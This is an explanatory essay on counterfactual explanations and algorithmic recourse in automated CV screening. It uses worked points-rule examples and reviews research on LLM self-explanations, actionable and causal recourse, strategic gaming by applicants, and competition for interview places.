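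In one of three runs, the model was more likely to switch to the option it had rejected when given the missing fact than when given an irrelevant sentence, with odds about 3.6 times as high. The other two runs did not confirm this. The clearest effect was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had criticised. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. The equivalent in hiring would be telling an applicant to get a certificate that is already on their CV.

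### Asking for the smallest edit

An employer could ask the model directly for the smallest change to a CV that would make it accept the applicant. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on questions of this kind, though not about hiring. The models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease, using two to four features for each task. With so few features, the researchers could run each model on every possible combination and find the smallest edit that actually changed its answer.

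When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models' edits nearly always changed the answer but were far too big. OpenAI's o3, asked to make a house expensive, proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. That is like telling the applicant to come back with ten more years of experience, every skill and the certificate. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of these edits were the smallest possible. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. An applicant might likewise be told to get "one more year of experience", which would leave them at 18 points. About 15% of the edits were now exactly right, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

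Mayne and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the failures. The models could compare distances well enough, and o3 did so perfectly. For one model, 91% of the failed edits still failed under all fifty rewordings of the question, so inconsistent decisions were not to blame. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answer to the altered case. The model treated the question as one about an external predictor. Instructions to predict its own answer raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

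Other studies disagree about how much larger models help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge film reviews and whether one sentence follows from another, then edit the texts to change their own verdicts. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability. Neither study included a model released in 2026. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify their reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but were often less successful at changing the verdict.

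The result of the check also depends on whether it is run in a new conversation or in the one where the model proposed the edit. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) compared the two. On an income task, edits proposed by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B changed the model's answer 67% of the time in a new conversation and 99% of the time in the original one. A rejected applicant's next CV will be assessed in a new conversation, so an employer who checks the advice in the original one will overestimate how well it works.

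### Testing edited CVs

The alternative is to treat the model like the fixed scoring rule and run it on altered CVs, but many times each. The search from the original proposal needs one adjustment, since the result now varies from run to run:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to Pr(f(x′) = pass) ≥ τ

As before, x is the CV as submitted, x′ an altered version and d the distance between them. Pr is the probability that the altered CV passes, and τ is the lowest success rate at which the employer will recommend a change, say 0.9.

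The employer first fixes the model, its settings, the instructions and the advert. The choice of model alone can matter a great deal: in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. The employer then scores the original CV and each edited version repeatedly, always in a fresh conversation. One version should contain an irrelevant addition, as in Rastogi's test, to show how much any edit changes the result. Ideally each version also appears in several layouts, so that a change which works only in bullet points does not pass for a general one. With invented figures, the results for the applicant might be:

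| Version of the CV | Passes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 20 |
| Irrelevant line added | 24 |
| One more year of experience | 31 |
| One more required skill | 72 |
| Certificate | 91 |

The message would then read: "With the certificate, and everything else the same, your application would have passed about nine times in ten, compared with two in ten as it stood." The applicant can see from the two figures whether the rejection was partly bad luck.

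An edit that passes 91 of 100 runs probably has a true success rate between 84% and 95%, while one that passes nine of ten could have a rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Searching through many edits adds another error, because some will look good by luck. If fifty edits each had a true success rate of only 50%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed nine or more of its ten runs. The employer should therefore test the best-scoring edit again on a fresh set of runs before recommending it. Testing five versions 100 times each takes 500 readings per applicant, or nearly five million for the 9,500 people whom the ICO's example company rejects without an interview. Running the tests only for applicants who ask would take less computing.

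Repeated testing shows what changes the result, but not why. For example, when Privacy International added a requirement for any one of six languages, including English, to a job on Manatal, a candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages.

The model's stated reasons can still suggest which edits to try. In the same trial, a Talenteria screening question asked which programming languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate listed C++, Python, "JS" and several others, and got one star out of four. The software attributed the low score to the absence of Java and C# and the presence of languages outside the expected answer. If that explanation is right, the candidate could have done better by leaving out a skill. Testing three edited answers, one that adds Java and C#, one that drops the extra languages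 and one that spells out "JavaScript", would show which of these changes, if any, raises the score.

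## Which changes an applicant can make

Testing edited applications shows which changes would have altered a decision, but not whether the applicant could make them. A program that only adds up points treats becoming ten years younger and taking a course as the same kind of change. The argument's third premise is that the applicant can make the recommended change through their own actions and without excessive hardship. Researchers call such a change actionable, and they call a set of actions a person can take to get a better decision in future recourse. Someone rejected for a poor school grade may have an accurate counterfactual explanation but no recourse if they left school ten years ago.

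### Searching only among allowed actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes a person could make. They studied rules that, like the points rule, compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. Their experiments are about credit, but they argue that hiring models should offer recourse too.

The first step is to sort the features by how they can change. Age counts as fixed, since no advice can change it. People can earn a PhD but not lose one. The number of credit cards someone holds can go up or down. Under the points rule, no feature is fixed, but applicants can only gain experience, skills and the certificate.

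The next step is to list the values that each feature may move to. Suppose the applicant could add up to two years of experience, up to two skills, and the certificate. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, including doing nothing. Each one gets a cost, and a solver then looks for the cheapest one that passes:

min cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = pass and a ∈ A(x)

As before, x is the submitted application and f is the decision rule. Two symbols are new: a is a set of changes to the application, and A(x) is the list of changes open to this applicant. The cost replaces the distance.

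Sixteen of the 18 combinations reach 19 points, all except doing nothing and working one more year with no other change. If each month of waiting costs the applicant the equivalent of £100, as in the earlier comparison, one more skill costs the equivalent of £700, the certificate £1,100 and each extra year £1,200. The solver therefore selects one more skill.

To offer a choice, Ustun and colleagues bar that set of features, run the search again, and repeat. The second result is the certificate. The third is the skill and the certificate together, at £1,800, because the procedure bars only the exact sets already listed. Two more years of experience would come sixth, behind three combinations that each include a change that was enough by itself. An employer using the method would have to remove these combinations.

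By default, Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change by how much it reduces the number of people ahead of the applicant. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile, which halves that number, counts as about 6.6 times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. The last steps probably are harder, but like the MAD, this measure is based on the other applicants and doesn't show how hard the change is for the person who has to make it.

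The method's main advantage is that it can prove that no allowed action works. Ustun and colleagues used this to check whole models. They trained nine versions of one type of model on data about 30,000 credit card customers, with a setting that made some versions rely on fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but only the versions with the most features gave everyone a way to get approval. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a payment. Ustun and colleagues suggest asking about recent defaults instead. An employer could make the same change to a feature such as "ever left a job within six months".

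Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, trained models to leave most rejected people a way to pass. They note that accepting everyone would also achieve this, but an employer with only 500 interviews to give can't do that. They report no noticeable loss of accuracy, but on income data the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, fell from 0.697 to 0.636.

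### When one change brings another

Like the original formula, this search treats each feature as if it could change alone. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what goes wrong with a loan example. A bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. One customer earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which makes $200,000. The closest altered case has $5,000 more in the bank. But customers in the example save 30% of their salary, so a salary rise also raises the balance. If the salary rises by $10,000, the balance becomes

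25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $28,000

and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, exactly enough. By the cost measure in the paper, which divides each change by the feature's range, the salary rise takes about half the effort of finding the extra $5,000. Both the salary and the balance have changed, so this outcome is further from the original case than the one in the counterfactual explanation, yet it is easier to reach.

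The same calculation applies to any feature that the person does not change directly. Its new value is its old value plus the change in the value predicted from the features that influence it. Karimi and colleagues then search for the action that requires the least effort, taking these side effects into account.

Suppose the course for the applicant's certificate also teaches one of the required skills. Taking it gives four years, three skills and the certificate, or 8 + 12 + 5 = 25 points instead of 21. With a cutoff of 19, the advice stays the same, because the skill alone is still cheaper. But suppose another employer uses the same rule with a cutoff of 24, so the applicant needs eight more points. A search that ignores side effects scores the certificate at only 21 and recommends two more skills for £1,400, although the certificate course would be enough and costs £1,100.

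Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 people whom a model had classed as poor credit risks. When side effects were ignored, the recommended actions required 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because they also prove that accounting for side effects cannot increase the effort required if the causal model is right. They measured effort within a causal model they had assumed, in which gender and age affect the size of a loan and its size affects the repayment period.

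No employer has a causal model of its applicants' careers, but an employer could at least read the syllabus of a certificate course before recommending it.

Karimi and colleagues add a category that matters for hiring, made up of features that change only as a result of other changes. People can't directly change their credit score, for instance, but paying off debts will change it.

### The advice at Hired

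Hired, an online recruiting marketplace, provides the fullest account of such advice on a real hiring platform. Candidates filled in a profile, and a machine learning classifier helped decide which ones to approve so that recruiters could find them. *Providing Actionable Feedback in Hiring Marketplaces Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), by Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues at the company, describes a way to tell candidates how to raise their scores.

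Nemirovsky and colleagues used data on 3,029 candidates in San Francisco who had registered between October 2019 and May 2020, 43% of whom had a positive outcome. Their classifier correctly predicted the outcome for 76.4% of the test profiles, while rejecting everybody would have been correct for about 57%. The classifier used 33 features, and they treated 27 of these as fixed, including education and years of experience.

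To find changes to the other six, they trained two neural networks against each other. One learned to propose changes to a profile that raised the classifier's score, and the other learned to distinguish the altered profiles from real ones. Once trained, the first network took under two milliseconds per candidate, compared with 1.7 and 7.7 seconds for two older methods, so Hired could have shown advice as soon as someone submitted a profile.

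The paper prints the results for two real candidates. A score of 0.5 was enough for approval, and this is what the method recommended to the first:

| Feature | Profile as submitted | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected salary | 165,000 | +15,000 |
| Words in the headline | 4 | +5 |
| Average words per job description | 77 | +19 |
| Experience relevance score | 0.72 | +0.46 |
| Skills popularity score | 0.63 | +0.76 |
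| Verified years of experience | 10.83 | −4.71 |
| **Classifier score** | **0.35** | **0.72** |

This is mostly useless as career advice, because an applicant can reduce their verified experience by nearly five years only by hiding some of it. The list of fixed features included years of experience but not verified years, so verified years could still fall. Specifying the directions in which each feature can change, as Ustun and colleagues do, would have ruled this out.

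The other candidate, who already wanted 180,000, was advised to ask for 60,000 more. The classifier had presumably learned that approved candidates tended to ask for more. Asking for more money is easy, but a higher figure may put off the recruiters the candidate is trying to reach.

The relevance and popularity scores come from Hired's own formulas, which the paper does not explain. Like the credit score, they can change only when something else does. A candidate would need to know which skills counted as popular, but the advice doesn't list any. The only two instructions anyone could follow are to write a longer headline and longer job descriptions, which may not make them a better candidate.

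Nemirovsky and colleagues measured what they called actionability only by the total size of the changes, so losing a year of experience counts as no less actionable than gaining one. The two printed examples also make the method look better than its average result. Their scores rose by 0.37 and 0.17, while the average gain over the whole test set, which included candidates who needed no help, was 0.08. The scores after each change come from the classifier itself, and the paper reports no candidate who received the advice or acted on it.

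Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues (2023) have since tried the idea on data from VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders. In *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability*, they trained a model on job listings to predict how many jobs a given set of skills would fit. They then looked for the fewest changes that would put a person's skills in the top tenth. The average across a sample of 1,000 CVs was 3.33 changes. They call this low, and it does make a short message, but it could mean learning three new skills before the next application. Their data allowed up to 5,000 features, so the recommended skills can at least be specific.

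The approach is better suited to a public service than to an employer, because advice about the whole job market does not depend on one firm's cutoff. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Employment Services*, Mazzine, Goethals and colleagues give an invented example in which a candidate should remove carpentry and sewing from their CV to look suitable for an IT job. They left testing with job seekers for future work.

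Other work on hiring uses counterfactuals to audit decisions for bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that neutralises proxies for protected attributes and checks whether a particular decision changes. This helps an auditor but does not show the applicant what to do.

### What the employer cannot see

Better constraints would have prevented the worst of Hired's advice. Barocas and colleagues doubt that constraints are enough, because an employer sees features, and the applicant has to find actions that change them. "One more required skill" could mean an evening course, a different role in the applicant's current job, or a few weekends with a textbook. These differ in price and in how long they take. The best choice can also depend on timing. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower could qualify by earning $5,000 more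 or by staying six months longer in the same job. If the raise would take six months of hard work, they may as well wait. If they need the loan now and can get a better-paid job at once, raising their income is the better choice.

People also tend to change in small steps and to miss their targets. Overshooting does no harm under the points rule, where more is always better. But a model might favour people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more, and then someone who follows advice to stay longer but stays too long is rejected again. A similar pattern may explain Hired's recommendation to have fewer verified years.

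A short explanation also leaves out what must stay the same. If an employer counts only recent experience and its message mentions only the certificate, an applicant might leave work to study for it full time and lose points they did not know they had. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or recommending changes that would put the applicant above the cutoff by some margin. The certificate, for example, would give a margin of two points, and the skill only one.

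An evening course can be easy for one applicant and nearly impossible for another who has the same application but looks after small children. A change can also affect parts of the applicant's life that have nothing to do with the application. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to change jobs to get better health insurance, but who would have to stay in their current job to follow a lender's advice to increase their length of employment. These side effects can also be good. A certificate that every employer in the field recognises may be worth more to the applicant than an easier skill that only this employer wants, but a search for the easiest change will still return the skill.

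Barocas and colleagues call the employer's need for private information a paradox, because collecting it would take away some of the autonomy that the explanation was meant to support. They concede that people tell their lawyers private things and follow advice they only half understand without feeling less free. But lawyers, unlike lenders, have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for whoever gives these explanations. Such a duty might require an employer to advise a rejected applicant to try a competitor.

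### Letting applicants state their own limits

Instead of gathering data, the employer could ask. The applicant would say what they cannot do, and the search would leave those actions out. The points rule shows what this would achieve. Each of these people has sent in the same application, with 16 points:

| What the applicant says | Cheapest change that still works |
|---|---|
| Nothing ruled out | One more skill |
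| "I need to reapply within three months" | Certificate |
| "I can't study outside work" | Two more years of experience |
| "Three months, and I can't spend over £500" | None |

The same application gives four different results, depending only on the applicant's answers. In the last row, the employer could truthfully say that the certificate would have been enough, but the applicant has no recourse within those limits. They are better off knowing this than paying for a course they can't afford, but it is much less help than the argument led us to expect.

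People seem to want a say in which changes are suggested to them. Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, surveyed 40 students and employees about a refused loan. Sixty per cent wanted to influence the bank's suggestions by stating preferences, and 30% preferred to receive several suggestions. Their method lets people divide the effort between features, set upper and lower limits, or rank the changes they would rather make.

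An applicant who rules out one change may have to make larger changes elsewhere. In one comparison, two invented borrowers wanted a loan of $8,072 over 30 months, and both preferred a shorter loan to a smaller one. One was willing to find a guarantor, and the method recommended $7,372 over 20 months. The other was unwilling to find one and had to accept $6,472 over 10 months.

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured such effects on a larger scale, using synthetic and real data. They distinguished hard constraints, which rule an action out, from soft ones, which only make it less welcome. Hard constraints could substantially reduce the share of recommendations that worked, and made the resulting profiles less realistic. Soft constraints did less damage, but the method still sometimes recommended the changes people liked least. Personal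 limits also exposed differences between social groups in the effort required, which matter for fairness.

Applicants may not know their limits in advance. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) criticises methods that assume people can put a number on the burden of every action. Reacting to a proposal is easier. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) built *GAM Coach*, a tool that shows a borrower some plans. The borrower can then mark a change as difficult, set an acceptable range or limit the number of changes, and the tool calculates new plans. In a trial with 41 online workers, people preferred the personalised plans to generic ones, but the loans were imaginary, so nobody had to carry out a plan.

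Job applicants may have a reason to hide their limits that loan applicants mostly lack. Budde and colleagues assume that people will state their limits truthfully, because a false answer only gets them worse advice. That holds if the answers are used for nothing else. But an applicant who says they can't study in the evenings or travel to a course may be revealing a disability or caring responsibilities to a firm they hope will hire them later. Many would sensibly keep quiet or give a vaguer answer, and would then get advice that doesn't fit their circumstances.

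One possible way around this is a tool like GAM Coach, which runs entirely in the user's web browser, so an applicant's answers need never reach the employer. But the employer would have to send its scoring rule to the browser of everyone it rejects.

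## Becoming a better candidate or only passing the screening

Suppose the applicant with 16 points learns that one more required skill would have been enough. They could spend four months learning it or add its name to their CV tonight. Either way they score 20, because the rule counts the skills listed on the CV, whether or not the applicant has them. Learning the skill is improvement because it makes the applicant better at the job, while listing it without learning it is gaming because it raises only the score. The argument's fourth premise requires improvement, so Hired's advice to write a longer headline does not satisfy it.

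The distinction is less clear when an applicant adds a skill they already had but forgot to mention. They are no better as a candidate, but their new score is more accurate. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that calling something "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

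### How applicants respond to a known rule

Computer scientists call the study of such behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

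Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between Jury, here the employer, and Contestant, here the applicant. Jury publishes a rule f that returns 1 for a pass and −1 for a rejection. Contestant then changes their features from x to whichever x′ gives the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of the change. Passing is worth 2 more than failing, so Contestant makes the cheapest change that passes if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. In money, suppose an interview is worth £500 to the applicant. Learning the skill costs them the equivalent of £700, so they won't bother. Listing it costs nothing, so they list it. Real applicants have scruples and fear getting caught, which the formula can include as part of the cost.

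The employer, as Jury, moves first and can allow for this gaming. If every applicant would invent one skill worth 4 points and nobody would invent two, the employer can raise the cutoff from 19 to 23. Applicants with an honest 19 points then reach 23 and those with an honest 18 reach only 22, so the same people pass as if nobody had invented a skill. For a broad class of cost functions, a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule. For cost functions in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little.

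A higher cutoff hurts honest applicants. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified, but the cutoff is set at 52 to keep out people who inflate their scores. People with a true score of 50 or 51 must then inflate it to pass. Under the points rule with a cutoff of 23, an applicant with 20 honest points would fail unless they lied.

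The game also leaves out improvement. Jury's accuracy is measured on Contestant's original features, so someone who spends four months learning a skill counts as no more suitable than before. This would be a poor model of job applicants, though it may be reasonable for spammers.

### Which features cause good work

Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write and share. Contributing may teach people to program better, in which case an applicant who contributes more will improve. Or good programmers may be more likely to contribute, in which case contributing more would raise only the applicant's score. The company's records would show the same link between contributions and skill in both cases.

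They measure the effect of a rule f on improvement as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is a person's real ability at the job and E is the average over everyone. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. If it is zero or negative, they say that it encourages gaming.

They then prove that any procedure that can reliably find rules with a positive I(f) must also be able to tell causes from effects. For example, suppose that holding a certificate is correlated with ability at the job, and the procedure must find a rule that raises ability when people can change only whether they hold the certificate. If the certificate raises ability, such a rule exists and the procedure will find it. If ability only makes people more likely to get certified, no rule can work and the procedure will report failure. The result therefore shows which causes which, and this usually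 can't be determined from records of past employees alone.

Miller and colleagues stress that the problem can still be solved. An employer could pay for the certificate course for a random half of its new recruits and compare the two groups' work a year later. Few employers run such an experiment for one line on a CV, and intuition is a poor substitute. A study that Miller and colleagues cite suggests that, contrary to what one might expect, rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity.

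A rule can encourage applicants to improve even if it relies on an effect of ability, provided that improving is the easiest way to change that effect. For example, a mark on a supervised exam doesn't make anyone better at the job, but for most people studying is easier than cheating. Advising applicants to earn the certificate in the points rule could therefore be sound if its exam is hard to fake, whereas the bare list of skills encourages applicants to make skills up.

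### Advice that aims at improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, apply this distinction to the advice and leave the screening rule free to use whatever predicts well. The search for actionable changes looked for the cheapest action after which the application passes. ICR looks for the cheapest action after which the person can probably do the job:

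min cost(a; x) subject to γ(a) ≥ 0.95

Here γ(a) is the improvement confidence, the probability that a person with application x can do the job after taking action a. The 0.95 is an example, and whoever gives the advice chooses the level.

Their argument for the change depends on what an employer can promise. If it guarantees an interview to anyone who follows advice that only helps them game the screening, it must interview people it knows are unsuitable. If it guarantees nothing, applicants may do the work for no reward. Advice that makes people better at the job avoids both problems, because any accurate rule will reflect the improvement.

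The applicant also needs to know how likely they are to pass, which König and colleagues call the acceptance confidence, η. Suppose the screening software estimates each applicant's probability of being able to do the job and passes those above a threshold t. If it judges improved applicants correctly, their scores will average γ. Those who pass score at most 1 and the others at most t, so the average cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

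η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With an improvement confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% of applicants who follow ICR's recommendations will pass. With a threshold of 0.9, the guarantee falls to 50%. An employer with far more capable applicants than interview slots is likely to have a high threshold, which makes ICR's guarantee weaker.

To give advice tailored to one person, the method requires a full causal model, with equations for how ability and every feature arise from one another and from unrecorded influences. The employer must then also judge the second application together with the first, because the first contains information that the second no longer shows. A less demanding version requires only a diagram of what causes what, with no hidden common causes, and gives average results for people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. König and colleagues admit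 that such causal knowledge is rarely available, and mention hiring as a field where even the prediction target is vague.

One of their four experiments resembles hiring. In partly simulated data, a model predicted programming skill from its causes, such as a university degree, and from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactual explanations recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code), and so did the method of Karimi and colleagues, which accounts for side effects. The people who followed this advice passed, but almost none became skilled. ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, and most people who did so became skilled, though it took more effort. The researchers wrote the causal model that generated the data and then gave it to the method, so the experiment shows how ICR performs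 when the causal model is known perfectly.

### When many people follow the same advice

Gaming can also spoil the advice for later applicants if the employer regularly updates its software with new data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that tells rejected programmers either to get a master's degree or to make regular commits on GitHub. Some tools make commits automatically every day. If enough applicants use one, commits no longer indicate skill, and an updated model stops rewarding them, even for people who wrote the code themselves.

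They prove that advice can undermine itself in this way only if it tells people to change an effect of ability, or if effects of ability influence who gets which advice. The second condition can spoil even the advice to get a degree. In their example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The model rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have little autonomy, a quality the data don't record. After they get degrees, only about 18% of them are qualified. If they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among all degree holders drops to about 43%. The new model passes only groups in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

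König and colleagues then ran simulations on several kinds of data and one real case, predicting first-year college grades. A third of the data for the updated model came from people who had followed the advice. In the college case, the acceptance rate of those who had followed ordinary advice dropped by nearly 80%. The rate for those who had followed ICR did not change in any setting. The simulations made effects easier to change than causes, which favours ICR, but effects are also easier to change on most CVs. The analysis also assumes a fixed cutoff, but *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that competition for limited places can move it.

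To rule out both problems, an employer would have to stop using effects of ability as inputs, and its predictions might get much worse. A compromise is to train the model to account for how people react to it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for loans by retraining the model on the altered data until it stops changing much. Models that accounted for causes gave borrowers less reason to game the model, but this method was also given the causal diagram in advance.

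### More mistakes near the cutoff

Even sincere improvement can make screening less accurate. Most counterfactual explanations send people to the nearest point that passes, and Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, observe that this is where a good classifier is least certain. Imagine 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 could have done the job, and suppose that half of the people exactly at the cutoff can do it. Everyone follows the advice and moves to the cutoff:

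| What the 100 applicants do | Able to do the job | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and stay rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Improve until they just pass | 50 | 50 |
| Change only their CVs | 10 | 90 |

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the error rate always rises if the classifier is the best possible one, the advice leads to the nearest passing point, and at least some people follow it. In one simulated example, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% when people really improved, and would have reached 50% if they had only gamed the classifier. For ordinary classifiers, the error rate also rises if a large enough majority of the rejected people who follow the advice really were unsuitable. How large the majority must be depends on how far the cutoff is from even odds.

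In experiments by Fokkema and colleagues, classifiers mostly became less accurate when rejected people followed the advice. On census data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38% when every rejected person did so. For one other type of model, paired with the method of Wachter and colleagues, errors fell from 15% to 5%. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions arise when a classifier does little better than chance on the people it rejects. Nobody had actually followed any advice, so they used a separate model to estimate the outcomes for people whose data had been altered.

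These conditions fit loans better than job applications. A lender can approve everyone who is likely to repay, but the ICO's example company has to reject 99 of every 100 applicants, many of whom could presumably do the job. If 60 of the 100 people in the table were capable from the start, and 80% of people at the cutoff were, real improvement would reduce the wrong decisions from 60 to 20, although the company could not interview them all. Mistakes also do less harm in hiring, since an employer who passes an unsuitable person wastes an interview, while a lender who makes a bad loan loses the money. And most people would call it progress if 50 of the 100 could do the job instead of 10, but the error rate would rise because the other 50 would pass wrongly.

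None of this helps when applicants game the screening. The employer's best response is again to raise the cutoff until the same people pass as before. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this leaves the error rate unchanged, so applicants do extra work and nobody gains. In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, a summary for general readers, Fokkema (2023) concludes that counterfactual explanations may still help people understand a model when nobody needs to act on them.

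Advice can also be designed to take applicants well past the cutoff. ICR with an improvement confidence of 0.95 would leave about 95 of 100 applicants who followed it able to do the job. This takes more work from each applicant, who might have to both get the certificate and learn the skill when either would have been enough to pass.

### Whether precise feedback teaches gaming

Employers can therefore object that precise feedback tells people what to fake. Hardt and colleagues report that this worry is a common reason for keeping decision rules secret, especially in credit scoring. They consider secrecy unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who cannot see the rule and estimate it from the data they have. Applicants with friends at the firm, or with classmates who applied, will estimate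 it best. Secrecy puts everyone else at a disadvantage, including honest people who want to know which course to take.

Applicants can also do much of the gaming that employers fear without feedback. AI-written CVs scored higher in Privacy International's trial, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference unrelated to the candidate's quality. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies the consequences in a mathematical model. The employer in the model sees each applicant's qualifications and work history but has to infer other qualities from material such as cover letters, which some applicants can polish more easily than others. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule comes ever closer to ignoring the letters. This result depends on the assumption that, among people with equal qualifications, the ability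 to polish a letter reveals nothing about ability at the job. If that holds, an employer loses little by revealing how it marks cover letters, because the marks were becoming useless anyway.

For other features, the employer could give advice only about causes of good performance. This requires the causal knowledge that ICR needs, or at least a defensible judgement about each feature. Applicants would get advice that is harder to follow, and sometimes none, if nothing they could change would make them better at the job. The advice might also not explain the rejection faithfully. Someone who narrowly failed because their headline was too short would be told to get a degree instead, and would have no grounds to complain about the headline. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposes giving fuller explanations to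 anyone who asks, but guaranteeing a better result only to those who follow the advice on causes. The fuller explanations would again show people what to fake, though without a promise that faking will work.

Checking claims deals with the problem more directly. An employer can confirm a certificate with its issuer and use a short test to see whether someone has a skill. It only has to test people whose claimed skills decide the result. Someone with 30 points who falsely claims one skill would pass anyway, but the applicant who returns with 20 points needs testing, because they would have 16 without the new skill.

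Tests take up applicants' time as well as the employer's money. In Qian and Yu's model, an employer that cares only about whom it hires may demand so much preparation that the effort cancels out nearly all the benefit of getting the job, even when the material no longer affects who gets hired. They suggest accepting people with strong qualifications directly and offering some of the others an optional route through more demanding material. They cite work by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap extra assessment restores a chance that inexperienced applicants lose when employers stop trusting written applications. An optional test would suit rejected applicants, because those who had listed a skill without learning it would have little reason to take the test.

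The employer could also publish its criteria before anyone applies. Applicants who had a friend at the firm or had been rejected before would then have no advantage, and the person with 16 points could have got the certificate first. But everyone would also know what to fake, so unverified features would lose their value faster, and the employer might raise the cutoff, which would hurt honest applicants. Publishing therefore works best for rules based on facts the employer can check. If the points rule counted only experience, certificates and tested skills, the employer could print it in the advert with little risk.

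## Whether the advice still works at the next application

Suppose the applicant with 16 points spends four months learning the extra skill and applies again with 20. The argument's fifth premise is that they will now get through. Advice is valid in this sense if people who follow it get the better decision.

Most research on recourse is modeled on bank lending, where one borrower's higher income doesn't hurt the next borrower. Job applicants, however, compete for a limited number of interviews. The scoring rule may stay the same for years while the cutoff changes every round, depending on who else applies.

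### Three people who follow the same advice

Eight people apply for five interview places at the employer with the points rule. The applicants with 24, 23, 22, 20 and 19 points get the places, and those with 18, 17 and 16 are rejected. The employer tells each of the three that one more required skill would have been enough. All three learn one and apply again in the next round, against five new applicants with the same scores as the five who got places.

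| | First round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants | 24, 23, 22, 20, 19 | 24, 23, 22, 20, 19 |
| The three who failed in the first round | 18, 17, 16 | 22, 21, 20 |
| Scores that get a place | 24, 23, 22, 20, 19 | 24, 23, 22, 22, 21 |
| Cutoff | 19 | 21 |

The applicant did what the letter described and missed out by one point. If the other two applicants had ignored their letters, 20 points would have been enough.

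Each of the three letters was true when the employer sent it, but only if the other two people did not also have the extra skill. If all three had already known it in the first round, the employer would have compared the same eight scores as in the next round, and the applicant would have failed then too. "Everything else the same" has to include everybody else's application, and readers probably don't take it that way.

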